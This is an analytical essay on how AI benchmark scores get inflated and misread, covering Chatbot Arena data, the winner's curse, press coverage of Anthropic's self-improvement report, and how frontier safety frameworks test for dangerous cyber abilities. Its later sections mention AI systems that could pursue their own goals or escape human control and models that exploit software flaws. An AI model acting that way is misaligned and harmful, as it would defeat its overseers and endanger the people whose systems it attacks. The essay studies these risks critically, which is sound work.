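Models from some companies also appeared in far more contests than models from others. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for a Reka model. Over the whole period, OpenAI received about 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Another 41 models whose makers had also published the training methods or data received 8.9%.

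The organisers objected that an early version of the paper put open models' share at under 9% without counting downloadable ones such as Llama, and said the true share was 40.9%. The current version lists open-weight and fully open models separately, and their shares total 38.6%, so little disagreement remains about the numbers. The inequality looks smaller per model. If the other 119 models were all proprietary, the average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight one, and 2.4 times as much as the average fully open one.

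This data matters because it shows developers what voters ask. A company that serves its own model can keep every question users send to it, while the maker of a model hosted by someone else could request only 20% of the data from its contests. Of the questions that reached Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Most questions are new, but a developer with one month's questions has already seen a small part of the next month's test.

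To measure the effect of training on arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. All three received the same amount of training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the data coming from the arena. The researchers then gave the models 500 difficult questions from ArenaHard, a test the arena's organisers had built from users' questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and picked the better one.

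| Share of training data from the arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The move from 23.5% to 49.9% would add about 200 points on the arena's scale, roughly ten times the gain from picking the luckiest of 27 equally good variants. If companies used their arena data in this way, preparation raised their scores much more than luck did.

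However, the organisers objected that the experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge, rather than human votes in the arena. Rankings on the two agreed very closely in the past (the correlation was 98.6%), but this need not hold for a model trained on arena data, which could learn to please GPT-4o more than it pleases people. The model with no arena data may also have been unusually weak at open-ended conversation, so that almost any chat data would have helped it.

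Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains were specific to the arena, but the scores are weak evidence for this, because practice at answering users' questions shouldn't be expected to help much with multiple-choice questions. A fairer test would have used conversations from outside the arena. Learning from what real users ask might well make a chatbot better for its customers. If so, the company with more data has an unfair advantage on the leaderboard but has also built a better product.

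### Models that stop taking part

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the arena's 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the arena had officially retired only 47. The 205 included between 87% and 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. The difference is modest, but retirement can distort a ranking even when it affects both groups equally.

A model's score depends on the questions people asked while it was active, and the questions change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is weak in English and strong in Russian will keep a low score if the arena retires it while most questions are in English, and other models will keep getting little credit for having beaten it.

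The researchers simulated this with four models and two types of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first type and 20% on the second. When the mix of tasks changed halfway through, removing one model at that point changed the order of the other three. The researchers chose these numbers to make the effect visible, so the simulation shows that the effect can happen but not how often it has changed the real ranking.

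### Why first place is overstated without any gaming

The winner's curse also arises on ordinary benchmarks, because their tasks are a sample of those the makers could have written. The model in first place is likely to have scored higher on this sample than it would on another. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks.

The method simulates the role of chance in which tasks a benchmark includes. A program draws a smaller set of tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, it draws 268. It ranks the models on this set and records how much higher the top model scored there than on the full benchmark. It does this 5,000 times, averages the differences, and scales the average down because scores on smaller sets are noisier.

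In February 2026, SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, each combining a model with a harness. Two tied for first place at 79.2%. Their expected score on new tasks of the same kind, estimated with the method, was 78.3%, 0.9 points lower. The benchmark's 500 tasks couldn't reliably separate the 13 entries in the leading group.

The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Any one of these seven could easily have been luck, but the year's total gain was not, because a median rise of 0.8 points means the 13 rises add up to at least 5.6 points. News reports of each new record were therefore much less reliable as a guide to progress than the trend over the year.

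Luck inflated the leader's score by more than one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The inflation was highest, at 3.86 points, on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks and 81 models. It was under 0.2 points on a customer-service test with 114 tasks, because the leader was far enough ahead to come first without luck.

Like other random error, this inflation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,000 tasks to reduce the inflation from 0.9 points to 0.45, and about 40,000 to reduce it to 0.1. These estimates assume that the same models compete and that the new tasks resemble the old ones.

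The researchers tested the correction by splitting each benchmark in half at random, finding the leader on one half and scoring it on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the leader's score fell by 2.38 points without the correction and by only 0.73 with it. These drops are larger than the inflation on the full benchmarks because scores on half a benchmark are noisier.

A hidden test set doesn't prevent the winner's curse, because the curse doesn't depend on anyone having seen the questions. The correction also wouldn't detect a developer that had trained on all 500 tasks, because its model would lead on nearly every random sample, leaving hardly any luck to correct for.

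### A search for inflation that found none

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that companies prepare for the benchmarks they advertise. If they do, their models should seem more capable on those benchmarks than on ones they ignore.

The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first put models and benchmarks on a common scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

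C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The values of C, D and α are the ones that best fit 1,324 published scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On this scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

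Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the optimized-for group and the rest would be about equally difficult. They compared nine optimized-for benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, with ten others by estimating every model's capability separately from each group. Because the capability scale has no natural zero, they put one benchmark in both groups as a fixed reference point, and repeated the analysis with different benchmarks in that role.

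Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks that companies report than on others. At 0.55 units a year, this is about two and a half months of progress. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each reference point. The random groups produced a gap at least as large between 10% and 37% of the time, and 22% on average. They therefore reported no statistically significant evidence that companies optimise for benchmarks or report scores strategically.

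A null result is informative only if the test would probably have detected a real effect. The paper does not estimate that probability, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, the measured gap needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units to count as significant. For the test to have a good chance of detecting it, the true effect needed to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months of progress. Few people who worry about benchmarks think the average score is inflated by that much. The measured gap is also in the direction critics would predict.

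The design has a more serious weakness, which more benchmarks wouldn't cure. Suppose that preparation raises every model's apparent capability by the same amount, g, on the benchmarks that companies advertise. The formula then contains

α((C + g) − D) = α(C − (D − g))

Better-prepared models and an easier benchmark produce identical scores, so the test can't distinguish them and will indicate an easy benchmark either way. The reference benchmark doesn't help, because its scores are the same in both groups, which keeps the models' average level nearly steady in both. Even if some developers prepared much more than others, this would mostly change the order of the models within one group and hardly move the average, which is what the test compares.

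The study also sorts benchmarks crudely, since a company can publish a score on a benchmark without having prepared for it, or prepare for one and never publish the result. Training for one programming test probably helps on another, which would raise scores in both groups and hide the effect. The researchers also left out systems heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, such as the many special harnesses for SWE-bench Verified. This was sensible for measuring general progress, but it removed some of the most likely cases of targeting. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself under consistent conditions, which excludes most selective reporting by companies.

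Google DeepMind, one of the companies studied, funded the work and employed two of the five authors. There is no sign that this affected the result, and the paper describes the test in enough detail for others to find its limits.

Other results in the same paper are better evidence against widespread distortion. A single number for each model explained 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. If developers had each concentrated on different benchmarks and gained a lot from it, one number wouldn't predict the scores so well. The largest exceptions were in the companies' specialities. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. These differences could come from preparing for the tests or from building models that really are better at programming or images.

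Ho and colleagues also compared the scores with an outside measure of the longest software tasks a model can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Capability estimated from all the benchmarks together explained 85% of the variation in task length. SWE-bench Verified alone predicted task length worse than guessing the average would have, although few models had results on both measures. Combining many benchmarks apparently shows fairly well which models are better, even when one famous benchmark doesn't.

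These findings are compatible with most of the evidence for inflation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found signs of preparation by comparing newer models with older ones. If nearly all developers of recent models prepared in the same way, a comparison of recent benchmarks would not show it, for the reason given above. The winner's curse adds only about a point to the leader's score on a typical benchmark, and bad luck among lower-ranked models offsets it in an average over all models. Chatbot Arena wasn't among the 38 benchmarks, so the test provides no evidence about private variants or training with arena data.

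The null result makes it harder to argue that some large companies owe their position mainly to preparing for tests while honest ones fall behind, because benchmarks generally agree with one another. Nearly all companies could still be preparing to a similar degree. The ranking would then be roughly right, but all the models would be worse at real work than their scores suggest.

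## What the press, the public and investors take from an announcement

An inflated score does little harm if everyone discounts it correctly, but whether people do so is harder to study than the scores themselves. Anyone can compare a company's announcement with a news story about it, but few can find out what readers concluded from the story, or what investors would have paid if they had never seen the story.

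### Two figures from Anthropic

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that AI was already speeding up AI development and might one day design its own successors without human help. "We are not there yet," they wrote, adding that this "recursive self-improvement" wasn't inevitable.

Their best-known figure was that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its production software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate included scripts and experimental code.

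The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the work, because engineers still direct Claude and review its code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, an increase that Favaro and Clark called "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as they would without it, and Anthropic thought even this was somewhat high.

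The second figure came from a test that Anthropic gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

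According to a footnote, the 52-fold figure "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Suppose the original code takes 52 minutes and Claude's version takes one. If a person had already cut the time to 13 minutes by making the obvious improvements, the same final version from Claude would count as only a 13-fold speedup. The comparison with the human researcher is more informative because both start with the same code.

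Even a real 52-fold speed-up of one step would have a much smaller effect on a whole project. If a step takes up a fraction p of the work and becomes s times faster, the project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster, a rule known as Amdahl's law. With p at 20% and s at 52, the result is only 1.24.

A complaint in June 2026 accused the German news programme Tagesschau of misreporting both figures. The accusation can't be confirmed without the exact words of the broadcast, because it would be accurate to report that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's new code, but not that AI does 80% of the company's development work. Other publications did make this kind of mistake.

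### How the claims changed

PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview accelerates AI development with 52x code speedup*, a machine-written summary, credited the model with "a 52x speedup in training AI models", the reading the footnote warned against. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* avoided this error. Its headline was much too strong, but it correctly described the 52x figure as the result of an internal optimisation test and included the human comparison.

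The 80% figure changed more as it was repeated. Cryptopolitan's newsletter article *Anthropic* said that Claude was generating its own successors and was "already 80% there", as if the share of code measured progress towards full autonomy. By August a viral post claimed that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents", and attributed the statement to Anthropic's president. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traced the number to the June report and found no source for the statement.

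Established outlets made smaller errors, often in a headline or an opening line. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* defined the figure correctly in the text, but its headline could suggest that Claude had written most of itself. The Decoder put the leaders' looser estimate of 90% in its headline. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) had a cautious headline but opened with the claim that AI soon "will be able to advance itself without human involvement". A television newscast summary from ABC News (2026) also changed Anthropic's "could" to "will".

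Journalists also disagreed about whether Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development. Favaro and Clark had argued for having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" it, and expected Anthropic to use that option if there were a way to verify that other leading developers were doing the same. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that the company was urging an industry-wide pause, and the German newspaper Die Zeit used "fordert" (demands) in its headline, *Anthropic fordert Pause bei Entwicklung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (Sales Prado, 2026). Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) included Favaro and Clark's conditions. The regional paper Rundschau Online wrote in the main title of *Vorstoß von Anthropic* that the company wanted the option of a pause, but in the title for browser tabs and sharing on X that it was demanding one.

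The stronger version had some basis, because Favaro and Clark thought slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. But Anthropic wasn't proposing to stop, and a reader who saw only Die Zeit's headline could easily have thought it was.

Accounts written with more time were not always more accurate. Twelve days after the report, Tham (2026) wrote in Singapore's Straits Times, in *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, that according to Anthropic, humans were no longer AI's primary builders. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) attributed to the report a warning that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years, a timeframe the report does not contain. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) said the latest models were beginning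 to show signs that they could escape human control. Favaro and Clark had linked that danger mainly to future systems that build their own successors. Some of these claims may have come from interviews with Anthropic's staff, but the articles presented at least the first two as coming from the report.

Anthropic was partly responsible. Its report gives the eightfold increase in code near the beginning, without the warning that it overstates productivity, and uses 2021–2025 as the baseline there instead of 2024. The warning about the figure of 52 is in a footnote, while the main text calls Claude "superhuman" at this kind of work. The title describes something that Anthropic itself said hadn't happened.

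Later coverage was sometimes more careful. In September, ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) used the word "helping". In November, the introduction to *Was passiert, wenn KI sich selbst verbessert?* (Geiping, Hoos and Simon, 2026), a briefing for German journalists, described AI as still primarily a tool for developers.

### How common the errors are, and who believes them

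These articles show that errors occur, but not how often. Measuring their frequency would require comparing a representative sample of stories with the company's text. Stories that merely repeat a company's claims would need a separate count, because a journalist can accurately repeat a claim that is itself misleading.

Mendes (2026), in *Four out of every ten social media posts contain misinformation*, reports that researchers at the University of São Paulo examined 5,000 posts about generative AI on Instagram and TikTok and found misinformation in about 40%. If the posts were a random sample, the margin of error would be only about 1.4 percentage points, so the result depends much more on how the researchers chose the posts and what they counted as misinformation. They studied social media rather than news reports, and general content about AI rather than companies' announcements, so the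 40% can't be used to estimate how often journalists misreport a benchmark.

It is also uncertain how many people believe what they read. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that use of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" surged on social media after Anthropic's report. People were clearly paying attention, but some may have shared the claim because they thought it was ridiculous.

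None of these sources measured what people believed before and after reading the news, so they can't show how much a milestone changes public beliefs about AI. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people either an accurate account of the 52-fold result or the version about training AI models in general, then asking how much faster Anthropic can now train a model. If 30% of the first group and 40% of the second gave badly wrong answers, about 360 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Asking again a month later would show whether the mistake lasted.

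Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, claims in a brief for policymakers that poor inferences from tests are driving misguided policies and investments. Its main example is GPQA, a respected set of very hard science questions. People often cite GPQA scores to support inflated claims about AI's reasoning. The example shows that people draw bad conclusions from a good test, but showing that this changed a policy would also require a decision that officials would have made differently if they had understood the score better.

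The brief recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup supports the claim that Claude is far better than a skilled researcher working for a day at speeding up the code for one small model. Because the test used only that code, it doesn't show that companies can now train AI 52 times faster.

### What investors do with a score

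Developers hope to impress investors, as well as consumers and fellow researchers, with benchmark scores, according to The Markup (2024). *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes an early case from 2015, in which the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet to support exaggerated marketing claims. The same paper reports that private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times the amount in 2013. That much money gives developers more reason to impress investors, but the increase had many causes, so it doesn't show how much a particular score was worth.

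OpenAI's pitch to Sequoia and Mantic's fundraising are suggestive for the same reason, and no more conclusive. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation*, a 2026 working paper by Alex Chan for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, may be a more direct study. Judging by its title, it seems to examine how the ease of extracting good scores from a benchmark affects funding. The bureau's citation doesn't include the paper's findings, so it isn't evidence that benchmarks mislead investors.

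Share prices could provide better evidence. In an event study, researchers compare a share's return on the day of an announcement with the return they would have expected from the movement of the whole market:

abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

The abnormal return is R − (α + βM), where R is the share's return, M is the market's, and α and β describe how the share normally behaves relative to the market. Suppose a developer's shares rise 3% on the day of a launch and the market rises 1%. If α is 0 and β is 1.2, the abnormal return is 1.8%. If the shares typically move by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, a single launch would not show that the announcement had an effect. Over 100 launches, the random error in the average would fall to about 0.2 percentage points, and an average effect of 1.8% would be easy to distinguish from chance.

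The effect of scores on share prices is hard to measure for the companies that matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic made nearly all their famous announcements as private companies, without a daily share price. Anthropic planned its stock-market debut for 19 November 2026, the day after the briefing by Geiping and colleagues. Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so even an important AI result may hardly affect their shares. Companies also tend to announce scores, prices and new products together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the scores.

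A rise in the share price wouldn't prove that investors had been fooled, because they might have correctly concluded that the new model would bring in more money. A better sign of deception would be a share price that rose after an inflated score and fell when outsiders corrected it. Llama 4 Maverick's drop from second place to 32nd on Chatbot Arena would be a natural case to examine, but stock markets worldwide were falling sharply that same week over American tariffs.

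Anthropic's own report shows how little the timing of an announcement reveals about a company's motives. Nolan pointed out that the report appeared as the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public, and Fudan University noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed the confidential paperwork only days before. Investors might like to hear that AI does most of a company's coding, but a warning that humans could lose control of the product is an unusual way to attract them. In its registration statement, where a company can face legal action for hiding known risks, Anthropic also listed risks from the way it develops models. The company may have been sincere and also aware that the report would attract investors.

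### When disbelief is the mistake

Lawrence Chan wrote an essay that mostly lists ways AI press releases mislead, but he warned readers not to let exaggerated headlines lead them to ignore announcements altogether. He thought that specific claims about benchmark scores were nearly always correct, and that a large gap between two models' scores was good evidence that the higher-scoring one was better. A small gap was weaker evidence. Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects and an OpenAI model scored 65%, but people generally came to regard the OpenAI model as more useful, partly because it was much better at programming.

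Even a flawed comparison can lead to roughly the right conclusion. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's scores with GPT-4's from a year earlier. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks that had scores for both. But after using the models, Chan thought Claude 3 was slightly better than any version of GPT-4 available at the time.

Companies can also understate what their models do. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of planning a biological weapon. According to Chan, students with access to the model did better at three of the stages and experts did better at all five, and the combined effect was statistically significant. OpenAI instead treated the stages as five separate tests, so each result had to meet a standard five times as strict, and it reported no significant effect. A reader who assumed that OpenAI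 was exaggerating its model's abilities would have underestimated the effect even more than the report did.

Discounting an announcement is better than ignoring it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is much better than the last one. A much better model would show a big jump in its score 90% of the time, but because developers prepare for the test, a model that isn't much better would show one 45% of the time. After seeing the jump, the reader should raise the probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.45), or 67%. If an independent test with the same error rates also shows a big jump, the probability rises to 80%, which is a fairly strong case even though preparation weakens each result.

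People who dismissed AI's progress in mathematics have often been wrong lately. OpenAI's false claim about the Erdős problems was a good reason to distrust that announcement, but not to conclude that AI couldn't solve such problems, because it soon did. Low scores can also mislead people who treat them as permanent limits, and those who read the first ARC-AGI-3 results that way were proved wrong within months.

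Disbelief can also do practical harm. While a hospital may waste money on an AI system because of an exaggerated score, a software company that dismisses every score may not fix its security flaws before attackers have models that can find them. Favaro and Clark reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that people were already struggling to fix them fast enough.

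## Effects on safety thresholds

The leading AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, in which they promise to add specific safeguards once a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Developers also have to interpret their own models' test results to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. If a developer tests less thoroughly for dangerous abilities than it does when pursuing prizes and records, a model could pass a threshold before anyone notices.

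### How three companies decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until it has reduced the risks enough. A model with Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

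GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, for its cybersecurity abilities. Before the launch, OpenAI said that test results and expert assessments together meant it couldn't rule this level out. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company now believed Astra had reached Critical. The post describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That description contains no score, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be.

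Anthropic has relied on judgement even more openly. Its policy used to include a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to explain in detail the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but warned that it was becoming hard to be confident of this. According to the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks, Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on most of the automated tests. The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. If those 16 were a random sample, the result would be consistent with up to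 about 17% of the staff disagreeing.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version promised to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The rewrite dropped that unilateral promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, relies largely on published Risk Reports, which outside reviewers may examine, and has an appendix of commitments relating to competitors.

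Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that begins with early-warning tests, moves to a broader assessment, and ends with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, explains that the new levels trigger an assessment and some protections when a risk is significant but still below critical. This gives the company some margin if a test underestimates a model's capabilities.

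At all three companies, employees use test scores as evidence when making a decision about a product their employer wants to sell. They can allow for a test's weakness if they know about it, but they can also be reassured by a low score without asking how hard the testers tried to raise it.

### Why measured danger might lag behind

The concern about milestones and safety rests on four premises:

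1. A high score on a public milestone brings a developer customers, attention and investment.
2. A high score on a test of dangerous ability brings duties, which cost money or delay a release.
3. Developers therefore put more effort into elicitation for milestones than for danger tests.
4. A test with less elicitation reveals less of what a model can do.

If all four are true, measured danger will lag behind real ability, and safeguards will arrive late. This could happen even if a company ran every danger test honestly but assigned fewer people to the work.

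The premise that elicitation reveals more ability is nearly certain. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system in one attempt, and its attempts are independent. It then has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁶). If the threshold is a 50% success rate, the model is far below it with one attempt and above it with 16. An attacker often needs only one success, so the higher figure is usually the better guide to the danger, unless failed attempts alert the defenders.

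Tools and prompts matter too. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for models with low and high elicitation, on tests that included hacking challenges and AI research tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, it forecast scores at the start of 2026 of 54% with low elicitation and 87% for the best systems. The record that February was 80.9%, so anyone who had planned for the lower figure would have been about 27 percentage points too low.

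Milestones clearly bring rewards, though nobody has reliably measured them. It's less clear how much the duties burden developers. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold, and it released the model on 3 September. The company may have spent a lot on safeguards beforehand, but the finding evidently didn't delay the release for long once it was public. At Anthropic, duties now depend less on scores, since the company publishes Risk Reports on its deployed models whether or not a particular test produces an alarming result. A developer has less reason to avoid a high score if little depends on it, but the score then also does less to protect the public.

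### How hard developers try on danger tests

Whether companies put less effort into danger tests is partly an empirical question, because system cards often disclose the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the details for about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. They include these:

| Test | Tester | How the tester scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking exercises | OpenAI | At least one success in 12 attempts |
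| Attacks on simulated networks | OpenAI | At least one success in 16 attempts |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web applications | OpenAI | Average success in a single attempt |
| SCONE-Bench, attacks on financial contracts written in software | Anthropic | At least one success in 8 attempts |
| Attacks on simulated networks | UK AI Security Institute | Average progress in a single attempt, with up to 100 million tokens |

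These numbers don't fit the simplest version of the argument. OpenAI allowed more attempts on two of its danger tests than on SRE-Bench, where it advertised results for one attempt and for four. The UK institute's limit of 100 million tokens is also high compared with o3's most expensive run on ARC-AGI, which used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, judging by its listed cost and the token price used to calculate it. A network attack is a much longer task than a grid puzzle, so it needs a bigger budget, but the limit doesn't suggest that the testers were trying to save money.

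The conditions on CVE-Bench were stricter. OpenAI counted single attempts and did not give the model a description of the flaw or the application's source code. This is a realistic test of an attack on a private system, but it would underestimate the danger to open-source software, whose code any attacker can read.

The argument is stronger when the milestone is very valuable. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, and Epoch AI's list describes no test for dangerous capabilities near that scale. A government or a rich criminal group might pay for such an effort against a valuable target. Testing every model this way would be extremely expensive, but a company could do it occasionally to find out how much its usual tests miss.

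Attempts and tokens are also only part of elicitation. Google DeepMind gave its olympiad model a collection of good solutions and extra training in proofs. The equivalent for a test of dangerous capabilities would be to train a copy of the model on attack exercises and see how good it became. Companies may do this more often than they disclose, but we can't tell from the numbers of attempts in their system cards, which also don't show how much engineering time went into improving each harness. There is good evidence that effort varies from test to test, and much weaker evidence that it is systematically lower when a high score would be unwelcome.

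One older case does fit the suspicion. OpenAI split its study of GPT-4 and biological weapons into five separate statistical tests, which made an effect harder to detect. But the split affected the analysis, after people had used the model, and it could have been ordinary statistical caution.

Tests that are too easy can also leave danger unmeasured. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releases partly by showing an upper limit on the risk, and that few remaining benchmarks can provide one. A model that fails most of a hard test probably lacks the ability the test measures, but if a model passes nearly everything, the test no longer shows how much more it can do. Claude Mythos Preview essentially reached the ceiling on two well-known hacking benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, so even a sincere developer would learn nothing from more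 attempts at them. The article suggests using unsolved problems, which have no known answers to memorise, although failure on a famous open problem would be weak evidence that a model can't carry out an ordinary cyberattack.

The timing of a test matters as well. Testers examined an early version of Mythos Preview and the version Anthropic gave customers in April 2026. The early version was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity, and the April version was much better. A company that set its safeguards by the early results would have underestimated the model it released. The opposite happened with o3 and Llama 4, whose tested versions were better than the ones customers received.

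### Claude Mythos Preview and the advertising of danger

An obvious objection to the whole argument is that danger can be good publicity. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors and customers that the model is extraordinarily capable. It would then have strong reason to elicit dangerous abilities thoroughly, and perhaps to exaggerate them.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. Anthropic didn't offer the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access, with up to $100 million in free use, so that they could secure their own software.

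Some people thought this was marketing. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a critic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that Anthropic seemed to be "planting seeds in the hype garden". The podcast host Rob Wiblin had made a video about Mythos that some viewers found alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on the question.

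In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute called the model a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement on attacks that need many steps. In June, Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence and separated two abilities that Anthropic had advertised together: finding flaws in software, and exploiting them (working out how to turn a known flaw into an attack).

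Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined the benchmarks, most of which measure this ability, into one index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap a little, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend.

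One of the big jumps was on SCONE-Bench, which Anthropic created and ran itself, but others were on tests by outsiders and would be hard to explain as publicity. In one of the UK institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. On a test of complete attacks designed by the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time, compared with 16.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

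It is much less clear how far the model had improved at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and a company that searches more code will find more flaws even with the same model. The 10,000 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic credited to Mythos Preview may also partly reflect the amount of searching.

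Older models were apparently already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, but curl is only one project and may have had few flaws left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, however, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers.

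Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which would save a lot of human work. Measuring the improvement properly would require giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same code, then counting the confirmed flaws each finds.

Anthropic was therefore right about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, but may have overstated its ability to find them. The company probably didn't restrict the model purely for publicity, because it gave up sales of its best model by doing so. But the restrictions did bring publicity, and the free credits introduced Mythos to many large potential customers.

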